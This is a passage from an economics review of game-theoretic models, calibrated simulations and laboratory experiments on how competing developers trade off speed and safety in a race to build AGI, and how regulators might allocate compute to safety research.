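Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes the firm more likely to build AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of doom once AGI arrives is higher.

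A simpler race with invented numbers shows the same effect, and allows us to vary the danger. Suppose that n developers have equal resources, and that each spends x on speed and the rest, s, on safety. A developer's chance of arriving first is its share of the total spending on speed. The winner's system causes a catastrophe with probability p = θe^(−s/2). A safe victory is worth V = 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every developer D. In equilibrium, each developer spends on speed until

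[(n − 1)/n] × (1 − p) × V = x × (p/2) × (V + D)

The left side is the developer's gain from a better chance of winning, and the right side is its loss from making its own system more dangerous.

| Developers | Resources each | Baseline danger | Loss to each (D) | Safety spending each | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 1 | 2.4 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 1 | 0.6 | 14.6% |
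| 2 | 10 | 40% | 1 | 3.5 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 3 | 3.4 | 3.7% |

Splitting the same resources among four developers instead of two more than doubles the chance of catastrophe. With two developers, doubling the baseline danger makes both spend more on safety, but not quite enough to cancel the increase. A larger shared loss also makes them more careful, and the chance of catastrophe falls.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms still race. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose a safe victory is worth 1, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent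 whoever wins. The winner's expected loss is 1.1, while every other firm's is 2.

In their model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. The extra resources also lower the risk of doom below the critical number, but raise it above that number. A likely reason is that spending on speed makes AGI arrive sooner, as well as improving a firm's chance of winning it. When AGI is worth having, sooner is better, but the benefit shrinks once arrival is already close, so a richer firm puts more of its money into safety. When AGI has a negative expected value, earlier arrival is a cost that discourages spending on speed. That cost also shrinks as arrival gets close, so a richer firm shifts its money toward speed.

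Greater danger would probably lower the critical number of firms, since it makes AGI worth less to any given group of them. An industry could then exceed that number without gaining any competitors, after which new funding would make the race more dangerous rather than safer.

The earlier paper *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) found that more competitors can make a race safer. In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player goes past an unknown limit, everyone suffers the catastrophe. If the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the gain from winning, and a technology twice as strong is eight times as likely to win, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7 percent with two players and 2.6 percent with ten. Slightly loosening restrictions is less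 likely to win the contest against nine rivals than against one, but just as likely to cause a catastrophe. In the later paper, by contrast, adding firms divides a limited pool of resources.

In Polborn's example, if every loosening of the restrictions becomes twice as risky, the players allow their technology half as much freedom, so the chance of catastrophe stays at 6.7 percent. This is the same pattern as with the Dutch dikes. If the danger is so low that even an unrestricted technology carries a risk below 6.7 percent, nobody imposes any restrictions.

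Developers respond more to a worse catastrophe than to a more likely one. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles while the prize stays the same, the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.7 to 3.5 percent. But these figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which no developer imposes any restrictions, because when one developer imposes none, the others can't make the world safer by restricting themselves.

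### A catastrophe that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, which is that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when competitors deploy. Two players are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy first. Deployment costs I. With probability q the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise both players suffer a ruin that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

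first to deploy: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

second: SqV − (1 − q)D

The ruin term, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Being first is better as soon as V exceeds

I/[(1 − 2S)q]

Deployment has a positive expected value for the first player only if V exceeds

[I + (1 − q)D]/[(1 − S)q]

Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there rush to deploy a system they expect to lose from.

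Suppose that deployment costs 10 and the AGI has an even chance of being safe. If it is safe, the second player gets nothing, and if it is unsafe, each player loses 100. Players rush to deploy once AGI is worth 20, but deployment is profitable on average only above 120. At a value of 60, the first player expects to lose 30 and the second expects to lose 50, so each wants to be first. If the loss from an unsafe AGI is 200 instead, players still deploy at 20, but deployment is profitable on average only above 220, so the worse catastrophe widens the suicide region without deterring anyone.

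A worse catastrophe can even speed up deployment if each player thinks it is the more careful one. If a player believes that its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, it expects deploying first to lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. With D at 100, that reduction is worth 10, enough to cover the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even an AGI worth almost nothing. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium. It grows in proportion to D, so the players most worried about catastrophe can be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

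Sharing the prize weakens the motive to be first. In the example with ruin at 100, the suicide region disappears if the second player gets about 45 percent of the value. Tan also shows that liability for unsafe deployment can eliminate the region, but only if it is set at 2D, the harm to both players. Few developers could pay that much after a real catastrophe, but Tan argues that the threat of liability could still deter them beforehand.

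Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy refrains too, so a more destructive war gives both countries more reason to wait. In Tan's race, waiting doesn't protect the second player, because the first player deploys anyway. If waiting did mean survival, players in the example would hold back until AGI was worth 120, and a worse catastrophe would make them wait longer.

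### When both developers can slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, give developers the option that Tan leaves out. Two firms each choose a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than full speed. There is no risk as long as neither firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. If either firm's does, both firms could suffer a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

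At full speed, a firm's own development makes its profit grow at rate α, while its rival's makes it shrink at rate β. When both race, their profits therefore grow at α − β. When both pace themselves to match safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no hazard. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and suppose for simplicity that the hazard, λ, is the same however far capability is ahead of safety. For firms that start level with each other and with safety, each unit of current profit is then worth

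pacing: 1/[r − g(α − β)]

racing: 1/[r + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the hazard that both firms avoid by slowing down, and the right side is the growth they give up. Below this cutoff, pacing can't last. A firm that breaks away and races does at least as well as it would in a joint race, because its rival can't go faster than it would in that race.

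Pacing isn't guaranteed above the cutoff, because a firm that slows down can't be sure that its rival will follow. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race regardless. By matching safety for a while, the leader avoids the hazard, but it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and its rival doesn't slow down. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate their model with α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, which are easier to read as annual rates when divided by ten. A firm's own progress then raises its profit by 20 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 10 percent, and both firms discount the future at 30 percent. If safety advances at half speed, the cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year. The table gives values in years of current profit.

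| Hazard when racing | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.00 | 4.35 | Racing |
| 7% a year | 4.00 | 3.70 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 4.00 | 3.13 | Pacing |

At 7 percent, both firms would prefer to pace, but they may race anyway because each expects the other to race. Neither can fix this alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

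Fudenberg and Koh also allow the hazard to grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. The same two cutoffs then apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the growing one. A higher hazard, more patient firms and faster safety progress all favour pacing. If safety advances at 90 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, the cutoffs in the example fall to 1 and 2 percent a year.

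Even firms willing to pace may not do so if capability is already far ahead of safety, because the technology they have built stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. In the example, two firms at the same level would pause for up to about eight months at a hazard of 7 percent a year, and up to 22 months at 12 percent. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would race. The longest pause they would accept is a little over three years at a hazard of 30 percent, but it is shorter at 100 percent, because the disaster would probably happen before the pause was over.

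Firms in this model can't buy safety, since its progress is outside their control. They can only reduce the risk through restraint, so the results describe their speed rather than their spending. But the example suggests that pacing firms would have more reason than racing firms to pay for safety research if they could. Raising safety's speed from half to 90 percent of full speed would increase the value of pacing from 4.00 to 4.76 years of profit. With a constant hazard, it would add nothing to the value of racing forever, because racing firms move faster than safety in either case.

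### Why the answers differ

The disagreement is partly about what "more danger" means. Tan's cancellation applies to the size of the catastrophe, not its probability. A player wins the prize only if the AGI is safe, so a lower chance of safety makes deploying first less attractive. If that chance falls from 50 to 25 percent in the earlier example, players deploy when AGI is worth 40 instead of 20. Fudenberg and Koh vary the probability of catastrophe and keep its size fixed, as the loss of all future profits. The two models therefore predict effects in the same direction when the probability changes.

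The two models differ on whether a larger loss from catastrophe encourages restraint. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to sustain pacing if they also counted the harm to society, which would make the loss larger. In their model, one firm's restraint can lead the other to slow down, reducing the risk for both. In Tan's model, a larger loss has no effect because if one player doesn't deploy, its rival does so at once. A player's restraint can therefore change who causes the catastrophe, but not how likely it is.

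Tan's players also can't make their own AGI safer except by waiting. In the earlier example of dividing resources, the shared loss D drops out of the gain from speed, as it does in Tan's comparison, but it still adds to the expected loss from running a more dangerous system, so a larger D led both developers to spend more on safety. The size of the loss cancels completely only when a developer is choosing between being first and being second with an equally dangerous system.

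RAND, a research institute, has published a model in which countries weigh the benefit of getting AGI first against the perceived risk. According to Tan, mutual restraint is stable in that model if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's own model reaches a different result, which Tan attributes to timing. RAND's players choose before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and assume the other will accelerate. Restraint can still be possible during a race, though, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down at any point.

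Tan argues that the acceleration of 2024 and 2025, when researchers were warning of extinction, is consistent with the suicide region. It is equally consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms race if they think the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and may race in the middle range if they don't trust each other. We would need to know what developers believed about the danger and about their rivals to tell the two explanations apart.

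Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to today's industry, in which developers release new models repeatedly, see most of what their rivals release and can change their plans between releases. Tan's assumptions would fit better at the end of the race, if a single deployment could decide the outcome before anyone could respond. In that case, danger might restrain developers for years but stop restraining them when it was greatest. Estimating the strength of the competing pressures requires models with realistic numbers, such as the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

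### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing depends on each firm noticing when the other stops pacing itself. AI developers use models internally before they release them, so a firm can race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between development and deployment. During the delay, the rival can't see the new model, which earns nothing and poses no risk.

Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can last at any delay if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it can last only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. The longest workable delay rises with the hazard, so greater danger makes pacing less vulnerable to secrecy. With the numbers from the table, that delay is about 10 months at a hazard of 6 percent a year, two years at 7 percent and six years at 9 percent.

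The assumption that hidden models endanger nobody is optimistic, because some dangers arise before release. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest an evaluator who works inside the company, perhaps from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a harsher case in which a firm that stops developing can't start again. Development creates the hazard, which disappears once both firms have stopped. If the hazard is low compared with the extra profit from further progress, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. If it is high, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too, which is roughly the position the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic took in January 2026.

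When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, the race ends at or before the point where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. A higher hazard makes that point come earlier. But when firms learn this only after a delay, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If the delay is long enough, both may race until the disaster happens.

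Distrust can have the same effect. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are willing to stop. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end. Faster detection doesn't always help at that level of trust. A firm that stops can expect its rival to notice sooner, but a firm also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

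### Letting a rival take the risk

A developer may also delay deployment because it hopes to learn from a rival's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can deploy an AI system now or spend a period testing it first. Deploying early wins a larger share of the market and reveals whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws the system and pays for part of the harm. The two systems are likely to have the same faults, so each firm can also learn about its own system from the other's deployment.

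As the probability that a system is unsafe rises, the firms go through three phases. At first they race, deploying early even though they would make more profit together by waiting. At higher probabilities, too few firms deploy early to maximise their combined profit, because each would rather learn from the other's deployment whether the system is safe. When the probability is high enough, neither deploys early, which maximises their combined profit.

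Firms can also deploy early for fear of missing out. In some cases, two firms that would otherwise wait will both deploy if each expects the other to. A race is more likely when the first-mover advantage is stronger. It is also more likely when the two systems are more alike, because a firm with a safe system is then more likely to have a rival whose system is also safe.

Danger discourages early deployment here partly because the harm isn't fully shared. A firm that waits avoids the losses its own system would have caused it, whatever its rival does. Waiting doesn't protect Tan's second player in this way. The result therefore fits accidents that mainly hurt the company responsible better than it fits a catastrophe that would ruin the whole industry.

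## Models with numbers attached

Economists get numbers from a theoretical model by calibrating it, or giving each parameter a value based on data where data exist and on judgment where they don't. A calibrated model shows how large an effect would be if those values were right. For AI catastrophes, the most important values are judgments, so the results below illustrate possible effect sizes rather than estimate actual ones.

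### What a society would spend

Jones starts with the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The sum is large because a person who dies would lose decades of remaining life. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time by giving up 5 to 10 percent of their income each year.

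That would be the price of removing the risk completely. Real spending removes only part of it, so the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where δ is the risk of extinction that remains, v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a 1 percent risk and a cautious η of 0.01, the right side is 1.8 percent, and society should spend a little under 1.8 percent of GDP.

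Jones's full model gives spending of 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The main reason for the difference is η, which is 0.275 if, as he assumes, spending a full year's GDP would halve the reducible part of the risk. Nobody has measured either number. In Jones's July 2025 slides, the rough calculation again gives 1.8 percent, but it assumes a risk ten times lower and spending ten times more effective.

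Each time the assumed risk doubles, from 0.5 to 1 percent and then to 2 percent, the best level of spending rises by about 7.5 percentage points of GDP. Halving the reducible risk takes one year's GDP, which is 10 percent of GDP for ten years. The rise would therefore be exactly 10 points if giving up income did not become more painful as spending increased.

Jones's simulations draw the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life at random. He ran them under three sets of assumptions.

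| Assumptions | Risk without spending | Average best spending (% of GDP) | Simulations with zero spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 0–2% | 8.1 | 33.1% |
| One future generation also counts | 0–2% | 18.4 | 15.0% |
| Only people alive today count, higher risk | 0–10% | 20.7 | 12.8% |

The top and bottom rows differ only in the level of danger. Average risk is five times as high in the bottom row, and average spending is about two and a half times as high. Zero spending is less common there but still occurs. Counting one future generation raises spending almost as much as the fivefold increase in danger, so the level of spending depends on ethics about as much as on forecasts.

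To check whether such sums are plausible, Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

Risk aversion matters even more in deciding whether to build the technology at all. Jones's slides summarise his earlier model of a society that can have 10 percent annual growth if it accepts a one-time chance of extinction. The society would accept a 33 percent chance with logarithmic utility, but 2 percent or less with somewhat stronger risk aversion, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption and lose everything if they die. If AI also halved death rates from other causes, even the more risk-averse society would accept about 25 percent.

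### Gan's laboratory

Jones treats safety spending as a single sum, while Gan's three papers from the autumn of 2026 model how a laboratory splits its computing power each month among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months, from when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research to when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Capability research speeds up as the models improve, so the second half of the progress takes only about three months, and it accounts for three quarters of the danger.

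Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces the hazard of every later model:

hazard = (danger from models in use + danger from each advance) × e^(−S)

Each month, S grows by

0.086 × [½ + ½√(safety share / 5%)]

The laboratory starts by giving 5 percent of its computing power to safety. At that share, half of its learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power and might come, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power given to safety. At a 5 percent share, the hazard at any given stage of development halves about every eight months. If the laboratory gave all its computing power to safety, twenty times as much, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

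The figure of 0.086 comes indirectly from the AI Futures Project, which judged that outside risk assessments and a government cap would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect and calculates how productive safety research must be for that to be true.

### A regulator with a fixed budget

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks how a regulator should divide a laboratory's computing power to minimize the chance of a catastrophe. The division may not reduce the value of the services customers receive over 18 months by more than 11.5 percent, or delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months.

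If the shares of computing power have to stay constant, the best plan raises safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent and takes the whole increase from customers. This assumes that customers could use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end. If the shares can change over time, a better plan gives safety more than a third of the computing power at first and returns it to 5 percent by the halfway point. Safety knowledge gained early protects against almost all of the danger, and early cuts hurt customers less because there are fewer chips and the models are weaker.

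| Assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed | Best constant safety share | Remaining chance, constant share | Remaining chance, more safety early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 25% | 14.8% | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 14.8% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

The safety share is the same in every row. To vary the danger, Gan multiplies the hazard at every moment by the same factor, which doesn't change which plan within the budget is safest. The budget is also fixed, so the regulator can't respond to greater danger by giving up more services. In Jones's model, society can give up more, so safety spending rises with the danger. When Gan triples the service budget to 34.5 percent, the share that customers can fund rises to about 31 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 41 percent.

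The best plan can change if danger grows because safety research is less productive. The regulator can take computing power from capability research as well as from customers. Taking a percentage point from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking one from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that the regulator should take computing power only from customers if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the total once development is complete. Otherwise it should take some from capability research too.

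If safety research were only a tenth as productive, that threshold would fall to 38.2 percent. Less productive safety research can weaken the case for slowing down, because a slowdown would then bring little new knowledge while exposing people for longer to the models already in use. In a version where customers can never use more than their original 45 percent, the best constant plan under the original assumptions cuts capability research from 50 to 40.7 percent of computing power. If safety research is a tenth as productive, the best constant plan leaves capability research at 50 percent.

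### A ceiling on monthly risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* replaces the service budget with a limit on the hazard in any month, close to the 1 percent that the AI Futures Project gives as an example. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so safety knowledge has to halve it almost six times. Even if all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the limit takes 17.2 months.

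The 12-month deadline leaves 30 months for everything. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan proposes putting all computing power into safety first and following the original development path later. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a laboratory that starts a year late can develop at the original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years, including all the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version of the plan needs only 7.5 months of learning at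 the start, and customers lose 4.1 percent.

If the final model were twice as dangerous, the laboratory would need one more halving, which would take at least another 2.9 months. If the danger rose enough, the regulator would have to drop either the ceiling or the deadline.

### Three laboratories in a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three laboratories that choose how much computing power to put into capability research. Finishing earlier raises a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. Gan fixes each laboratory's safety share at 5 percent, so the model can show how danger affects speed but not how it affects safety spending.

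A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard enough. If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the total hazard would make up for receiving profits later. A racing laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which raises the required reduction to 0.75 points. The risk of losing the prize raises it by another 7.5 points. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would put half their computing power into capability research, which makes their speed an assumption of the model rather than a prediction.

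Gan then imposes higher safety shares on every laboratory.

| Safety share at every laboratory | Capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A 25 percent safety share makes it less dangerous to go fast, so the laboratories speed up by moving computing power from customers to capability research. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 46 percent under Gan's formulas. Speeding up therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit of the safety share. Most of the remaining gap between 46 percent and 4.1 percent exists because the laboratories were already racing.

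The common rule behind that 4.1 percent is extreme. With a 5 percent safety share, it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power and lengthens the time to completion from 18 months to 69. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so it would grow almost 3,000-fold over those 69 months, even though the laboratories would use hardly any of it for research. If the rule can delay completion by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent instead of 5.8 percent.

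The risk falls less when only one laboratory slows down than when all three follow the common rule. If one laboratory alone adopts the rule's pace, the other two cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.

How laboratories respond to greater danger depends on where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, when safety research is a quarter less productive, each month of delay removes less hazard, so the laboratories raise capability research from 50 percent to the maximum of 95 percent. The chance of catastrophe rises to 89 percent.

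If instead the hazard doubles at every stage and the prize stays the same, each month of delay removes twice as much hazard. By Gan's formulas, the laboratories would cut capability research to about 7 percent and take about 30 months. The chance of catastrophe would be 94 percent if they had not slowed down, but slowing down reduces it to about 71 percent, slightly below the original 75. The extra caution roughly offsets the extra danger, as with the Dutch dikes.

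### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's three papers can't confirm one another, because they use the same model and take their main inputs, including the 12-month deadline, from the AI Futures Project's example. The regulator's best customer-funded plan would leave a 43 percent chance of catastrophe if the pause lowered the chance to 30 percent instead of 40, and a 58 percent chance if the pause lowered it only to 50 percent.

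Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates should be lower because they don't assume the 18-month development that Gan models. But if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the race model can't reproduce its assumed speed, because the laboratories would put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a prize for arriving early.

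The assumption that safety work has square-root returns is another judgment. Under it, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent speeds up learning by about 60 percent. If returns diminished faster, with an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.5, learning would speed up by only 19 percent. With capability research held at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would then fall to about 66 percent instead of 46 percent.

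Gan may also be too pessimistic about safety research, because learning in the model depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not the amount. A laboratory with eight times as many chips learns no faster if the share is unchanged. In one variation, the part of learning that uses computing power also grows with the square root of total computing power. A constant safety share of 14.5 percent then leaves a 35 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 58 percent.

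The numbers are an even poorer guide to what a company would choose. At $10 million a life, a 1 percent risk of killing all of the roughly 340 million Americans is an expected loss of $34 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that would lose everything in the same catastrophe has an expected loss of $10 billion. To justify the same spending, a safety measure would have to remove 3,400 times as much risk for the company as for the country.

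None of these models includes a company that sets its own safety budget. In Jones's model society chooses the budget, and in two of Gan's papers a regulator does. The racing laboratories choose only their speed. Gan notes that if they could also choose their safety share, they would move computing power from customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. To usefully calibrate a developer's own response, a model would need to include the revenue the developer gives up for safety and what it believes its safety work achieves.

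## Laboratory experiments on prevention and races

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can raise the risk of catastrophe while holding everything else constant, which nobody can do with a real AI company. But the participants are students or online volunteers who play for a few euros or pounds. They answer to no board or investors, and they lose only a payment if a catastrophe happens. Their choices can show whether people respond in the direction a theory predicts, but not how much a company would spend.

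### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 online participants raced in pairs as rival technology companies. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. In every round, each participant chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did. The participant ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize.

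Unsafe moves created a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the participant had earned in the race. Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback. Their risk was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had made unsafe moves half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

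| Maximum risk | Average share of unsafe moves | Risk to a winner with that share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% |

The maximum risk was nine times as high in the last row as in the first, but participants were only slightly more careful, so the risk to a typical winner was about eight times as high.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play safe more often when the risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. In the earlier race theory by Han and colleagues, developers switch from mostly unsafe to mostly safe work at a risk of 78 percent if unsafe work is one and a half times as fast. Although 60 percent is below that threshold and 90 percent is above it, participants behaved almost identically in the two versions.

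Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version afterwards. Its participants played unsafe more often, and the difference is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison. But South Africans made up 69 percent of the participants in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version. In a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference could easily be due to chance.

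The rules of the game may explain part of the weak response. Suppose that a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A participant who also always plays safe earns 59 points. One who makes a single unsafe move finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. This participant can expect about 99 points, while one who plays unsafe in every round can expect only 12. Greater danger is therefore a strong reason to avoid playing unsafe in every round, but a weak reason to avoid a single unsafe move against a careful rival.

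### Rivals' moves and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han also tested whether unsafe moves came from competition or from a willingness to take risks. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe. The state of the race, especially the rival's previous move, did predict unsafe moves.

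The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's last move was unsafe, which would turn a 50 percent chance into a 70 percent chance. Part of this increase may reflect pairs in which both people were reckless from the start. Among participants whose own last move was safe, the odds were 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival in one regression. In a regression that gives each pair its own starting level, they were only 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

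The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both participants had played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by 27 or 34 percent, depending on whether the regression controls for the first move of the race. Only the larger estimate is statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.048). When the participant had just played unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with people who were ahead more likely to play unsafe again.

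Trailing participants also had a reason to play unsafe besides catching up. Only winners and tied participants could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points without any danger. An AI developer in last place has no such protection, because a model it rushes out can cause a disaster even if a rival has already won the market.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. Those policies may well be sensible, but the experiment didn't vary that pressure. They found most of these patterns by exploring the data and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

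Fernández Domingos and Han also ran a computer simulation in which artificial players copy strategies that earn more. When the players almost always copy the more successful strategy, unsafe play dominates at a 10 percent maximum risk and safe play at 90 percent. To match the human data, they had to make copying nearly random, so that a player adopts a strategy that earns 10 points more with a probability of only about 52 percent. The simulation therefore gives little independent support to the theory, since it fits the data mainly by allowing for a lot of noise.

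A setback in this race hurt only the participant who had it, like an accident that ruins one company and spares its competitors. In other experiments a setback hurts the whole group, which is closer to a shared hazard, and in some of these, participants responded much more clearly to danger.

### Groups that pay to avert a loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether a group would pay to prevent a disaster that would hurt all its members. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats part of the experiment, describes the rules. Six people received €40 each, and in each of ten rounds each could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90,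 50 or 10 percent chance of losing it all.

An equal share of the target was €20 per person. The table compares what each member could expect to keep if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Average kept if nobody pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | About half the groups reached the target |
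| 50% | €20 | €20 | Groups generally missed it |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | Groups generally missed it |

At a 10 percent risk, paying would have cost more than it saved on average, and at 50 percent a risk-neutral group had nothing to gain from it. So people broadly did what the theory predicts. Reaching the target removed the danger completely, so all of it was reducible, and people paid more when it was larger. The experiment doesn't test how they would respond to danger they couldn't reduce.

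Even when the risk was 90 percent and paying was clearly worthwhile for the group, many groups failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups narrowly missed the target. Their members gave up nearly half of their money and still faced the same 90 percent risk as a group that had paid nothing. Each member had a reason to hold back and hope that the others would make up the difference. Rival developers have the same temptation when safety research by any of them would protect them all.

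### When nobody knows how much is enough

Milinski's groups knew exactly how much prevention they needed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people are unsure of that amount. They divided 400 German students into groups of ten, and each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

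In other versions, the students bought their chips before a spinning wheel set the size of the loss, the number of chips needed, or both.

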